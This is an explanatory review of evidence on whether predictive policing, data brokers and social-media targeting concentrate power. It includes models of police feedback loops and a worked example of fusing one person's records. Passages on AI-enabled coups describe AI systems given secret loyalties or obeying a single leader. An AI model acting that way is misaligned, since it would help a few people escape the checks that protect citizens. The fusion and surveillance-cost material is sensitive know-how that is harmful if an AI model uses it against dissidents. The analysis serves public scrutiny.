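# Predictive policing, data brokers and social-media targeting: the evidence on AI surveillance and the concentration of power

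## The three technologies and what concentration of power means

Predictive policing is the use of statistical or machine-learning forecasts to decide where police go or whom they watch. American police departments began experimenting with it around 2009. The trade in personal data is older and grew mainly out of marketing. Data brokers collect or buy details about people from other sources and resell them. Social media let anyone with suitable software read what millions of people post and choose which messages reach them. Researchers have mostly studied these technologies one at a time, asking whether they work, whom they treat unfairly and how much they reduce privacy. A newer worry is about what writers on AI risk call concentration of power. If one government or company combined the forecasts, the purchased data and the social-media tools in a single system, a small group of people might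 be able to watch and pressure a very large one, with little to stop them.

### Predicting places and people

Predictive policing has no agreed definition. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the record of a June 2024 workshop held by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, lists six definitions from speakers, one broad enough to include almost any tool that makes police more aware of people or places before a crime. The workshop's chair, the criminologist David Weisburd, noted that police forces have largely dropped the term but still use data to anticipate crime. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, traces the usual way of dividing the field to a 2013 guide by the research organization RAND. RAND separated forecasts of where and when crimes will occur from forecasts of who will offend and who will become a victim, and added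 a category for software that identifies possible suspects in past crimes. In practice, two types emerged, one for places and one for people.

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime will occur. One early tool borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks, because certain property crimes seem to lead to more crimes nearby. The same thieves come back, or whatever made the street an easy target is still there. The software combined the type, time and place of past incidents with calls to the police, and mapped 500-by-500-foot squares where the risk of a particular crime had risen. Officers then patrolled those squares or parked a car in them. Some data show a similar pattern for shootings. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that in Philadelphia, in the two weeks after a shooting, another one within 400 feet was 33 percent more likely than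 expected.

The seismology-inspired tool did not use arrest data, which reflects where the police were as well as where the crime was. Software that learns from arrests can start a feedback loop in which police send officers to a street because of its forecast, the officers make more arrests there, and the new arrests raise the street's next forecast.

A person-based prediction is a score for how likely a named person is to offend or become a victim. Los Angeles ran a simple version, Operation LASER. According to the National Academies' workshop summary *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the program gave people points for factors such as gang affiliation or an arrest with a handgun. Officers received pictures and details of the people with the highest scores and decided for themselves what to do when they met one.

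Police use such scores less often than maps, but the scores matter more for the question of power because they direct officers to particular people rather than places. The same calculation could add points for attending rallies instead of for handgun arrests.

Precision and recall measure how good such a list is. Precision is the share of people flagged who turn out to be true cases. If 100 people are on a list of likely shooters and 10 of them go on to shoot someone, its precision is 10 percent. Recall is the share of all true cases that the list flagged. If 200 people in the city shot someone that year, the same list has a recall of 5 percent.

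### What a data broker sells

The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2014), which polices consumer markets, studied nine data brokers and found that they obtain and share vast amounts of information about consumers, typically without the consumers' knowledge. The FTC defines data brokers as "companies that collect consumers' personal information and resell or share that information ..." (quoted by the legal-news site Mondaq). This definition includes many businesses that would not call themselves brokers. Brokers hold data ranging from purchase histories, incomes and past addresses to the movements of individual phones.

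Companies can sell records of phones' movements largely because of the advertising ID, a resettable code that lets advertisers recognize the same phone across apps. The code contains no name, but it lets a company link a weather app opened at breakfast to a game opened on the same phone at lunch. If both apps report their location, the company knows where the phone was at both times. Apps share the code in several ways, including through the automatic auctions that fill advertising slots. Gizmodo, citing the news site 404 Media, reported that the US Department of Homeland Security buys location data that comes from advertisements on phones.

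American officials call data bought this way commercially available information. The Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information*, a policy page from the US spy agencies, defines the term as data of a type that companies customarily sell, lease or license to the public or to private buyers. It also includes data that a company knowingly and voluntarily supplies for the government's exclusive use. It excludes anything an agency gets by compulsion, such as a court order. The definition therefore depends on how the agency got the data, not on how revealing they are. A month of a person's location data counts if an agency buys it, but not if a judge orders a phone company to hand it over.

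### Finding people and influencing them

Discussions of "AI surveillance" often conflate two different ways that governments and companies use social media. One is social-media monitoring, the automated search and analysis of posts, accounts and contacts to find or assess people. For example, *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, reports that the Department of Homeland Security has confirmed using digital tools to analyze the posts of visa and green card applicants for "extremist" rhetoric or "antisemitic activity". The commentary points out that much depends on who defines those terms, and on whether criticism of a foreign country could count against an applicant.

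Microtargeting means using data about a person or small group to choose or write a message for them. A campaign might show tenants an advertisement about evictions and their landlords one about property tax. With a language model, it could write a new text for every recipient. Monitoring and microtargeting can draw on the same brokers' files, but one can succeed without the other. A government could be very good at finding its critics, for example, and still fail to persuade them. Monitoring only has to find the right person, while microtargeting has to change what someone believes or does, which is much harder to establish.

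### One driver, four records

Data fusion means linking records from separate sources to the same person, vehicle or device. An invented example shows what it adds. Nora Vance repairs school buses in an American city, rents an apartment, and drives a ten-year-old hatchback.

A roadside camera reads a car's license plate and records the number, place and time. A single scan shows only that the car passed a junction at, for example, 6:40 on a Tuesday evening. The vehicle register gives the owner's name and address, but not who was driving or where the car went next.

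Her phone's location data fills the gap. A free app reports the phone's location with its advertising ID, so a broker's file shows an unnamed device at one address at night, at a bus depot on weekdays and in a church basement on Tuesday evenings. Pattern-of-life analysis means working out someone's habits, home, workplace and contacts from repeated records like these. The device's night-time address matches the address on the vehicle register, and the device and the car travel together, so the phone can be linked to her name and its records show where she drives.

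Nora's bank records have her name on them from the start. They show rent, groceries, a clinic's fee and ten dollars a month to a tenants' association. (Under the third-party doctrine, Americans generally lose constitutional protection for records they give to a company such as a bank.) On their own, the payments suggest mild sympathy with a cause. When an analyst compares them with the phone's location records, the Tuesday evenings in the basement look like the association's meetings, and the analyst can see which days she went to the clinic and how long she stayed.

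Nora also posts under a made-up name. She complains about the mayor, and once posted a photograph of folding chairs in a basement. The posts are anonymous on their own, but someone with the other records could use the time and setting of the photograph to trace them to her phone, and then to her. The same records could also link her to people who never posted anything, because eleven other phones were in that basement on the same evenings.

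From the joined file, an official could learn that Nora helps to run a group that opposes the mayor, who else belongs to it, and where its members will be next Tuesday, none of which appeared in any single record. The official could use the file to raise her risk score, to send the other eleven members advertisements that discredit her, or to have a patrol car waiting outside. The file could also be wrong. Her brother might borrow the car on Tuesdays, or the phone might belong to a neighbor in the same building. Every conclusion based on such a bad match would be unreliable, and Nora would have no way of knowing.

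In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into "a comprehensive picture" of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people at once. He published the statement in February 2026 while refusing to let the US Department of War use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance. It gives one side of a contract dispute, but the buyers of the data had conceded much the same two years earlier. ODNI (2024), the office that coordinates American intelligence, wrote that data people often regard as not especially sensitive can raise significant privacy and civil-liberties concerns when agencies aggregate it and apply sophisticated analytic tools. A patient detective could have assembled Nora's file by hand, but software makes it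 much easier to do the same for every driver in the city.

### Concentration of power and its signs

Concentration of power is a lasting shift that lets fewer people or bodies decide for, or coerce, many others, with less check from courts, voters, officials or rivals. Other writers use stricter definitions. The announcement *New 80k problem profile* describes a small group amassing "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else." Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. They reserve "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a few actors severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. No city police force could meet that definition. The broader definition is more useful for judging evidence because it covers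 changes in a single city or agency long before anything irreversible happens.

If such a shift were under way, we should see that those in charge need fewer people to coerce many, that fewer checks can stop them, and that their opponents are less able to organize.

Coercion has always required many staff, who can refuse to take part. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies might slowly lose control to AI, argues that a government cannot antagonize its own police and soldiers too far, because they may disobey, overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automation weakens that restraint. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point about large projects in general. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone who needs a workforce of that size must persuade it that the work is acceptable.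 An AI developer can try to build the capacity to refuse into its models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude, which compare the model's duty to refuse illegitimate grabs for power with that of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. The restraint then depends on a company's design choices rather than the consciences of many separate people. Evidence that human restraint is weakening would include a fall in the number of analysts and officers per person watched, and in how many of them could refuse. Falling staff numbers alone would be weak evidence, since a police force that solves more burglaries with fewer detectives may just be more efficient.

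Checks are easier to observe because they leave written records. Warrants, council budget votes and inspectors' reports each give someone outside the chain of command a chance to halt a program. Power is concentrating if an agency can buy data it once needed a warrant to obtain, or if a program continues unchanged after a damning audit. Some checks have worked, as when Los Angeles ended Operation LASER after its police inspector general found no strong evidence that the program reduced crime.

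The ability to organize is the hardest to measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it could put any pressure on the government. People may also avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they think someone is watching, which is known as the chilling effect. Possible signs of either include arrests of organizers before an event, shrinking membership, and protests that stop happening. But people may stop protesting because they are afraid or because they are content, and a count of protests can't show which. AI could also help people who organize. 80,000 Hours lists greater transparency and wide access to capable models among the forces that might keep power spread out.

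Loss of privacy is different from concentration of power. If a broker sells Nora's shopping history to forty competing retailers, she loses privacy to all of them, but none can give her orders. Biased policing is also different. Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, told the National Academies workshop that predictive algorithms had fueled a style of patrol that too often over-polices communities and harms people of color. That is a grave wrong, but it can happen without any change in the number of officers, the courts or elections. It also happened without software. Ratcliffe recalled sergeants sending extra officers wherever they expected trouble, with biases nobody could inspect. Conversely, a system that made no errors and treated every group alike could still concentrate power if it gave one office an accurate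 file on each of its opponents.

Concentration of power does not by itself amount to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper that sorts proposed routes to disaster, holds that anyone who claims it does must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The paper includes cases in which the technology does exactly what its operators intend.

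### What each kind of evidence can answer

No study measures concentration of power directly, so the evidence comes from several kinds of indirect research. A mathematical model or simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions, for instance whether a feedback loop would form if police recorded crime mainly where they patrolled. An audit can check whether a real force behaves that way by examining whom a working system flagged, how often it was right and what officers did next. Field trials test whether crime fell by comparing places where police acted on forecasts with similar places where they did not. Such trials are scarce. The criminologist Youngsub Lee and colleagues found 161 studies of place-based prediction, but only six combined randomization with a real-world test. Most of the others checked forecasts against past crime. The review did not cover ethical questions, and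 a program that cuts burglary may or may not shift power.

Procurement and court records show who bought which data or software, what they paid and what authority they claimed, but a contract is poor evidence of how heavily anyone used the product. Persuasion experiments test whether a tailored message moves people more than a generic one. For governments that publish little, researchers turn to leaked files, which can reveal what the police collect and whom they look for, but rarely how typical the office that held the files was. Statistics across regions come closest to measuring the third sign, since they can show whether places that bought more surveillance later had fewer protests. But governments may buy cameras where they expect unrest, so researchers have to separate the effect of the cameras from the reasons for buying them.

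## The argument that combining them concentrates power

Few of the writers who fear this combination set out their whole argument in one place. A complete version has to draw on several of them, and it has six premises:

1. To coerce a population, a government must know who resists and have people willing to act on that knowledge.
2. AI cuts the labor of watching people and sorting them.
3. The data market supplies records about people without a judge's approval.
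4. Prediction turns those records into lists of people to act on.
5. Monitoring and targeting weaken organized opposition.
6. Few bodies hold the combined system.

If all six claims are true, those few bodies can coerce more people than before with fewer staff and fewer checks, which is a concentration of power.

### The people a government needs

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that soldiers and officials restrain coups because they can refuse to take part, and that this restraint would disappear if AI could do their work. The paper describes three ways AI might make a coup possible. The head of a government or company could deploy AI systems that obey only that person, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others then adopt, or a small group could keep the most capable systems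 to itself.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applies the same reasoning to autocrats already in power, whose subordinates often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. Both works are mostly about AI that could replace soldiers and strategists as well as clerks, which is much more than police forecasting software can do.

However, a government may not need to know who resists. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe how Iran installed street cameras that use AI to detect women breaking the dress code. The cameras did not end the defiance or keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A government can kill on that scale without knowing protesters' names, but only if a great many people are willing to shoot.

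Predictive policing, purchased data and social-media tools replace the people who watch, but not the people who make arrests. Some kinds of coercion need nobody at the scene, however, because an official can cancel a visa or block a bank account from a desk. *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025), an essay by the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, opens with the example of "Catch and Revoke", a program under which the US State Department planned to use AI to help review the posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of alleged terrorist sympathies.

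### The cost of reading a million people's posts

Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government on any number of issues, including people who never said so openly. A simpler task illustrates how much labor is involved, using assumed figures that are easy to check and change.

Suppose a million people each write three posts a day, averaging 30 words, for a total of 90 million words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, without stopping to think or take notes, reads 14,400 words an hour. Reading one day's posts would therefore take 6,250 hours, or about 780 eight-hour shifts. At $30 an hour, that would cost $187,500 a day, or about $68 million a year.

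Companies that sell language models charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. The posts come to 120 million tokens a day, and instructions and the model's answers might double that. At 50 cents per million tokens, processing 240 million tokens costs $120. If the model flags one post in a hundred for human review, the review takes 62.5 hours, or about eight shifts, and costs $1,875. The total is $1,995 a day, roughly a ninetieth of the cost of having people read every post.

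Nearly all of the remaining cost is for people to check the flagged posts. A tenfold increase in the model's price would add $1,080 to the daily bill, while doubling the number of posts it flags would add $1,875. Anastasopoulos and Lian see the reliance on human checks as a serious weakness, because alerts pile up when a government requires the checks, and the system loses the speed that made it attractive. If the government skips them, even a small error rate produces thousands of mistakes.

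The comparison also exaggerates the savings, since hardly any agency would have paid 780 people to read everything rather than search for keywords or follow up tips. Cheaper reading mostly changes how many people an agency can watch. Amodei, for example, believes the US government could probably record all conversations on street corners without violating the Constitution, but until now nobody could have sorted through so much talk. With AI, the government could transcribe and interpret it, and work out the loyalties of many or most citizens.

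### Records without a judge

In his February 2026 statement, Amodei wrote that American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that there are no federal limits on what the government can do with such data, and that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does not explicitly forbid the practice either. Amodei's company sells AI to defense and intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in the technology seeming powerful, but anyone can check his description of the law.

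The supply of records also tends to grow. Venkatasubramanian, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls this a "surveillance ratchet". To infer something about one person, a company needs data about many. It can then sell that data to buyers who want to draw different inferences, and who then want more data of their own.

Defenders of these purchases can answer that the same tools solve crimes. Phone locations might show that one device was near five burglaries, and a search of public posts might lead detectives to a trafficker. Stricter rules would leave some of those cases unsolved, and buying the tools does not prove repression. Still, a judge would examine the purpose of a search, among other things, and the same records that help find a burglar can also identify the organizer of a rent strike. Crime-fighting gives agencies a popular reason to keep the tools, so the capacity to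 coerce could grow without anyone intending it, whether or not officials then use it against their opponents.

### From records to lists

Records on a million people are of little use to a police chief until someone picks out individuals. Forecasting software is sold as a way to do this, but its forecasts come from patterns across many people. Venkatasubramanian points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a score only places someone in a group that behaves a certain way on average.

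In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in detail against relying on such scores. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 systems that predict something about individuals and help decide how to treat them. They examined eight closely and identified seven recurring flaws, including that people's futures are hard to predict. Their example is a tool that the health-technology company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed that the tool ranked patients who would develop sepsis above those who wouldn't 76% to 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A 2021 study put the tool's figure at 63%.

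Another flaw arises when officials use a tool on a population that differs from the one it was trained on. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds lead to too many detentions.

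Political threats are even harder to predict because they are rare. In an example from Anastasopoulos and Lian, one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat, and a system correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of everyone else. Among a million people, it flags 99 of the 100 threats along with 9,999 harmless people, so just under 1 percent of those flagged are threats. A system that wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 10,000 would produce a list that was about half right, so their conclusion that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic goes too far. But nobody has shown that political behavior is predictable enough for a system to be that accurate.

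Opponents are also not always rare. If a third of a city dislikes the mayor, software can find plenty of critics without many false alarms. Finding them doesn't always require a forecast, either. The tenants in Nora's church basement had already attended the meetings, so an official would only need to identify them. Wang and colleagues' criticism applies to predictions of future events, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. The premise is therefore much stronger for lists based on what people have done than for lists based on what they might do.

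### Rulers who believe bad data

Surveillance might also weaken the rulers who rely on it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that autocrats struggle to get honest information because officials manipulate the numbers that decide their careers and citizens hide opinions that could get them punished. Software trained on such data tends to confirm what the ruler already believes, and in a country without a free press or legal opposition, few people can safely point out the mistake. China, for instance, built an online disease-reporting system after the 2003 SARS outbreak. But when Covid appeared in Wuhan, local officials punished the doctor who first reported it and kept telling Beijing there were no new cases.

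Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, conceded that these were "plausibility claims" and described a test by Eddie Yang. Yang used a Chinese social-media company's model for detecting politically sensitive content to analyze 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. He found that self-censorship had left too little open dissent in the data for a model to learn to recognize it well. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to evade detection, and that governments might use posts from X or Facebook to make up for what domestic data lacks.

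This evidence concerns software that learns from what people say. Phone locations and bank payments are harder to fake. A tenant who never criticizes the mayor online may still carry a phone to the meeting, though she may eventually learn to leave it at home. A misinformed government can also stay in power, as the Chinese Communist Party has since 1949 despite poor information about public opinion. Bad data could help bring a government down and so end the concentration of power, but it could also make the government more dangerous while it survives.

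### Inaccurate systems can still intimidate

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that automated systems concentrate power among the organizations that use them, whether or not the technology works well. People judged by these systems often have no way to challenge the result. Wang and colleagues describe how Dutch officials using a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, leaving families with enormous debts. There was eventually some political accountability, as the whole cabinet resigned.

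A system with low precision can still deter dissent, as long as it flags dissidents much more often than other people. In the example of the million people, over 99 percent of those flagged are innocent, but a real opponent has a 99 percent chance of being flagged and everyone else has a 1 percent chance. Anyone thinking of joining the opposition therefore has a strong reason not to. If the system flagged people at random, that reason would disappear, because staying quiet would protect nobody.

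People may also overestimate what the system can do. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. The bluff relies on the chilling effect and is fragile, because people who see the system make obvious mistakes may stop fearing it and become angry.

Officials can also use a system as a pretext. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. The codes did not have to be accurate to give officials a public-health excuse for restricting the depositors' movements.

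### Whether opponents can still organize

Facial recognition, movement tracking and predictive policing have made it significantly harder for dissidents to organize anonymously, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). It cites China's monitoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as the clearest case. Amodei worries that future systems could stop opposition before it grows, and *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the same concern.

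But opponents adapt to surveillance. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against Covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that surveillance designed to identify individuals did not work well against a mass response. The government lifted many of the restrictions within weeks, under economic strain as well as public anger. Surveillance had failed to prevent the protests, but the authorities still detained or pressured some of the protesters afterward.

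Writers disagree even more about persuasion. Amodei worries that a personalized AI agent could get to know someone over years and shape all their opinions. Farrell and colleagues found no good evidence for this sort of mind control. They argued that algorithms have trouble getting shoppers to prefer one of two nearly identical products, and that political beliefs are probably much harder to change. They wrote in 2022, before chatbots were widely used, so their evidence cannot rule out Amodei's prediction about a very different technology.

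### Who holds the system

In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute lists Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main companies in the AI market. The list is evidence about who makes the models, but it does not show that few organizations control the combined files, because many police departments could license the same model and keep their records separate.

Competition might keep predictive policing, data brokers and social-media targeting separate, because agencies guard their data and budgets from one another and a company can refuse a customer, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But the customer may then go to another company with looser terms, and residents cannot switch to a rival police department. Amodei argues similarly that even if several countries had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people.

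Courts, legislatures and independent inspectors are a stronger check than competing suppliers, because they have authority over the agency itself. Amodei fears that even these checks could weaken, because AI tools need so few operators that officials might get around the safeguards that normally stop a democracy's military and intelligence agencies from turning on its own population.

### Testing the premises

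The claim about labor, that software lets fewer people do more surveillance, is the easiest to test. An agency's staff lists and caseloads from before and after it bought the software would show whether this happened. If a backlog of alerts kept the same number of analysts busy, the claim would fail for that agency. Purchase orders and internal legal advice can show whether officials bought data to avoid getting a warrant.

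When a system produces lists of people, auditors can measure its precision, but they should also compare how often it flags political opponents and everyone else, and find out what officials did to the people it flagged. To measure the effect on opposition, researchers need studies of self-censorship as well as persuasion experiments and regional statistics. Contracts, data-sharing agreements and access logs would show who controls a combined system, if governments released them.

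The premise that coercion depends on willing people is harder to test with studies of software. Historians can compare crises in which soldiers obeyed with crises in which they refused, but the governments in all of those crises needed soldiers.

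## Mathematical models and simulations of crime prediction

Feedback loops are possible because the police create some of the records used to train forecasting software. Researchers have used mathematical models and simulations to work out when a loop forms, how strong it becomes and how to correct it. Much of this work concerns PredPol, a system inspired by earthquake models, which Los Angeles and other cities used to choose patrol areas.

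### How PredPol scores a street

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the formula. It is a self-exciting point process, meaning a model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. The software divides a city into cells 150 meters square and calculates for each one:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in cell n at time t, and μₙ is the cell's background rate, which the software estimates from the previous 365 days of records. Σ adds up the contributions of all earlier crimes in the cell. Each earlier crime happened at time tᵢ, so t − tᵢ is the time since then. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, ω is the rate at which its effect fades, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

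Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday adds 0.018 to today's rate, nearly doubling it. After ten days the same burglary adds 0.007, and after thirty days only 0.001.

Nobody can observe which burglaries set off others, so the software starts with a guess for μ, θ and ω. It uses these values to estimate the probability that each crime is an aftershock, uses those probabilities to improve the values, and repeats until they stop changing much. It then ranks the cells and puts the top 20 on a map for the next shift.

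The formula contains no information about race, which PredPol said removed the possibility of the civil-rights violations seen with other predictive systems (The Markup, 2021). But the formula uses only recorded crimes. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) points out that the comparison with earthquakes fails here because seismographs are everywhere, while a crime is recorded only if someone sees or reports it. Mohler's team also acknowledged that the model does not account for police intervention. The model therefore cannot distinguish whether a street has more recorded crime because more crime happens there or because more police patrol it.

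The forecasts also tend to stay in the same places. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of the cells flagged on a given day were flagged again the next day, and 62 percent were flagged 30 days later. This persistence gives a feedback loop time to develop, but it is not evidence of one, because some streets do have persistent crime.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with one officer and two districts, Eastside and Westside. An urn holds one ball for every crime on record, red for Eastside and black for Westside. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. In the simplest version, residents report no crimes, and the officer finds crime at the district's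 true rate.

Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with 60 red balls for Eastside and 40 black ones for the other district, perhaps because police used to patrol Eastside more. The next crime the officer finds has a 60 percent chance of being in Eastside, which would then have 61 of 101 records. Otherwise Eastside would have 60 of 101. The probability-weighted average of these two shares is 60 percent. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so Eastside's expected share stays at 60 percent and adding records does not, on average, correct the original error.

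In any single run, Eastside's share of the records fluctuates before it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts, here Beta(60, 40). Only about one run in fifty would end with Eastside at half or less. If the records had started at 6 and 4, about one run in four would. A long biased record is therefore harder to overcome than a short one. If the officer tossed a fair coin each morning instead of drawing a ball, each district's share of the records would eventually approach half.

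The same arithmetic could apply to lists of people. If officials watched Nora Vance's tenants' association more closely than other groups, they would record more about it, and software trained on those records would rank it higher next time.

If a day's patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in Eastside and an 11 percent chance in Westside, Westside's fair share of patrols is about 52 percent. But the paper proves that the officer will eventually go to Westside every day. A visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to Eastside, and each added ball makes further visits more likely, so Westside's share doesn't settle at 52 percent.

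The proof concerns the long run, which could take many years to reach. If the districts start with 60 and 40 records, the model's average growth rates imply that they would need roughly 6,800 new records to have equal totals. That would take about a year for a force that recorded 20 crimes a day, but almost two centuries for a lone officer who recorded one every ten days.

Reports from residents also weaken the effect, because people call from both districts wherever the officer is. If calls match true crime and count as much as the officer's discoveries, the paper's formula gives Westside 53.6 percent of patrols instead of the correct 52.4. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports reduce the error without removing it, though in this example only about one percentage point remains. The error would be larger if the officer's discoveries counted for more.

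The correction is to discard a larger share of discoveries from places the patrol was more likely to visit. Crimes reported by residents don't need this correction. When the officer goes to Eastside 60 percent of the time, the software ignores 60 percent of the crimes found in Eastside and 40 percent of those found in Westside. If crime is equal, then out of every 100 discoveries, 60 come from Eastside and 40 from Westside, and the software keeps 24 from each. These balanced records gradually shift the patrols toward an even split. If the crime rates are instead 10 and 11 percent, the software keeps records in a ratio of 10 to 11. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people whom they were more likely to sample.

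A department could filter its data this way without access to the vendor's code. It would need to know whether an officer discovered each crime or a resident reported it, and how likely a patrol was to be in the area. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise.

### Oakland's drug records

The best-known simulation with real police data is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They studied drug crime in Oakland, California, because a public-health survey had estimated drug use independently of the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared fairly evenly spread, but police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

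Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. The algorithm did not use race, but the locations of past police records were enough to produce the disparity. To test for a feedback loop, they increased the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm would have sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted cells rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

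The Markup noted that Lum and Isaac's study involved no actual predictions, and critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, that the argument was not specific to drugs or PredPol, and that the feedback loop did not depend on the estimates of drug use. The loop did depend on patrols finding 20 percent more crime. Lum and Isaac assumed that figure rather than measuring it, so their simulation shows what happens if patrols find extra crime, but not how much they find.

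Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction on PredPol. They compared two areas of Oakland, the one with the most recorded incidents (609) and a randomly chosen one with 7. Estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61 percent of patrols. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at 61 percent. With the correction, they fluctuated around that figure.

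Lum and Isaac also worried about accountability. People can reasonably expect a police chief to justify a decision to send more officers to a neighborhood, but software makes the same decision look scientific and race-neutral. A feedback loop would further weaken accountability, because the department's own patrols would produce the evidence for its next deployment.

### Baltimore

These studies did not test whether PredPol was worse than the simpler methods it replaced. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, January 2026) compared PredPol with traditional hot spots policing in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. The study represented hot spots policing with kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a smooth bump on a map at each past crime and adds the bumps together. It ran KDE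 on a month of records and, to match the data PredPol received, on a year or more.

The team took 207,447 crimes from the city's public records and simulated 300 days of policing, starting on January 1, 2019. Each day, the software assigned officers to neighborhoods, the officers detected some of that day's crimes, and those crimes were added to the records used for the next forecast. One officer in a neighborhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime there, two had a 75 percent chance, and three had an 87.5 percent chance. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. In the settings with reports, each crime had a 40 percent chance of being reported.

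To measure racial fairness, they compared the average share of officers in neighborhoods where Black residents were the largest group with the share in mostly white neighborhoods. They also compared each group's share of police with its share of crime. They measured inequality among individual neighborhoods with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all receive the same and approaches one when a single neighborhood receives everything. They defined accuracy as the proportion of crimes that officers detected.

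PredPol had the best average accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings, and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. In six settings, it also spread officers most evenly among neighborhoods. But its results often got worse as the simulation went on.

| Number of settings, out of eight, in which the gap grew | PredPol | KDE, one month | KDE, long-term |
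|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality among neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

By the last day, long-term KDE was the most accurate system in six settings, so Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's advantage might not last beyond 300 days. PredPol's accuracy is also partly due to their definition of detection, in which a second officer in a neighborhood adds only half as much as the first. This favors systems that spread officers out.

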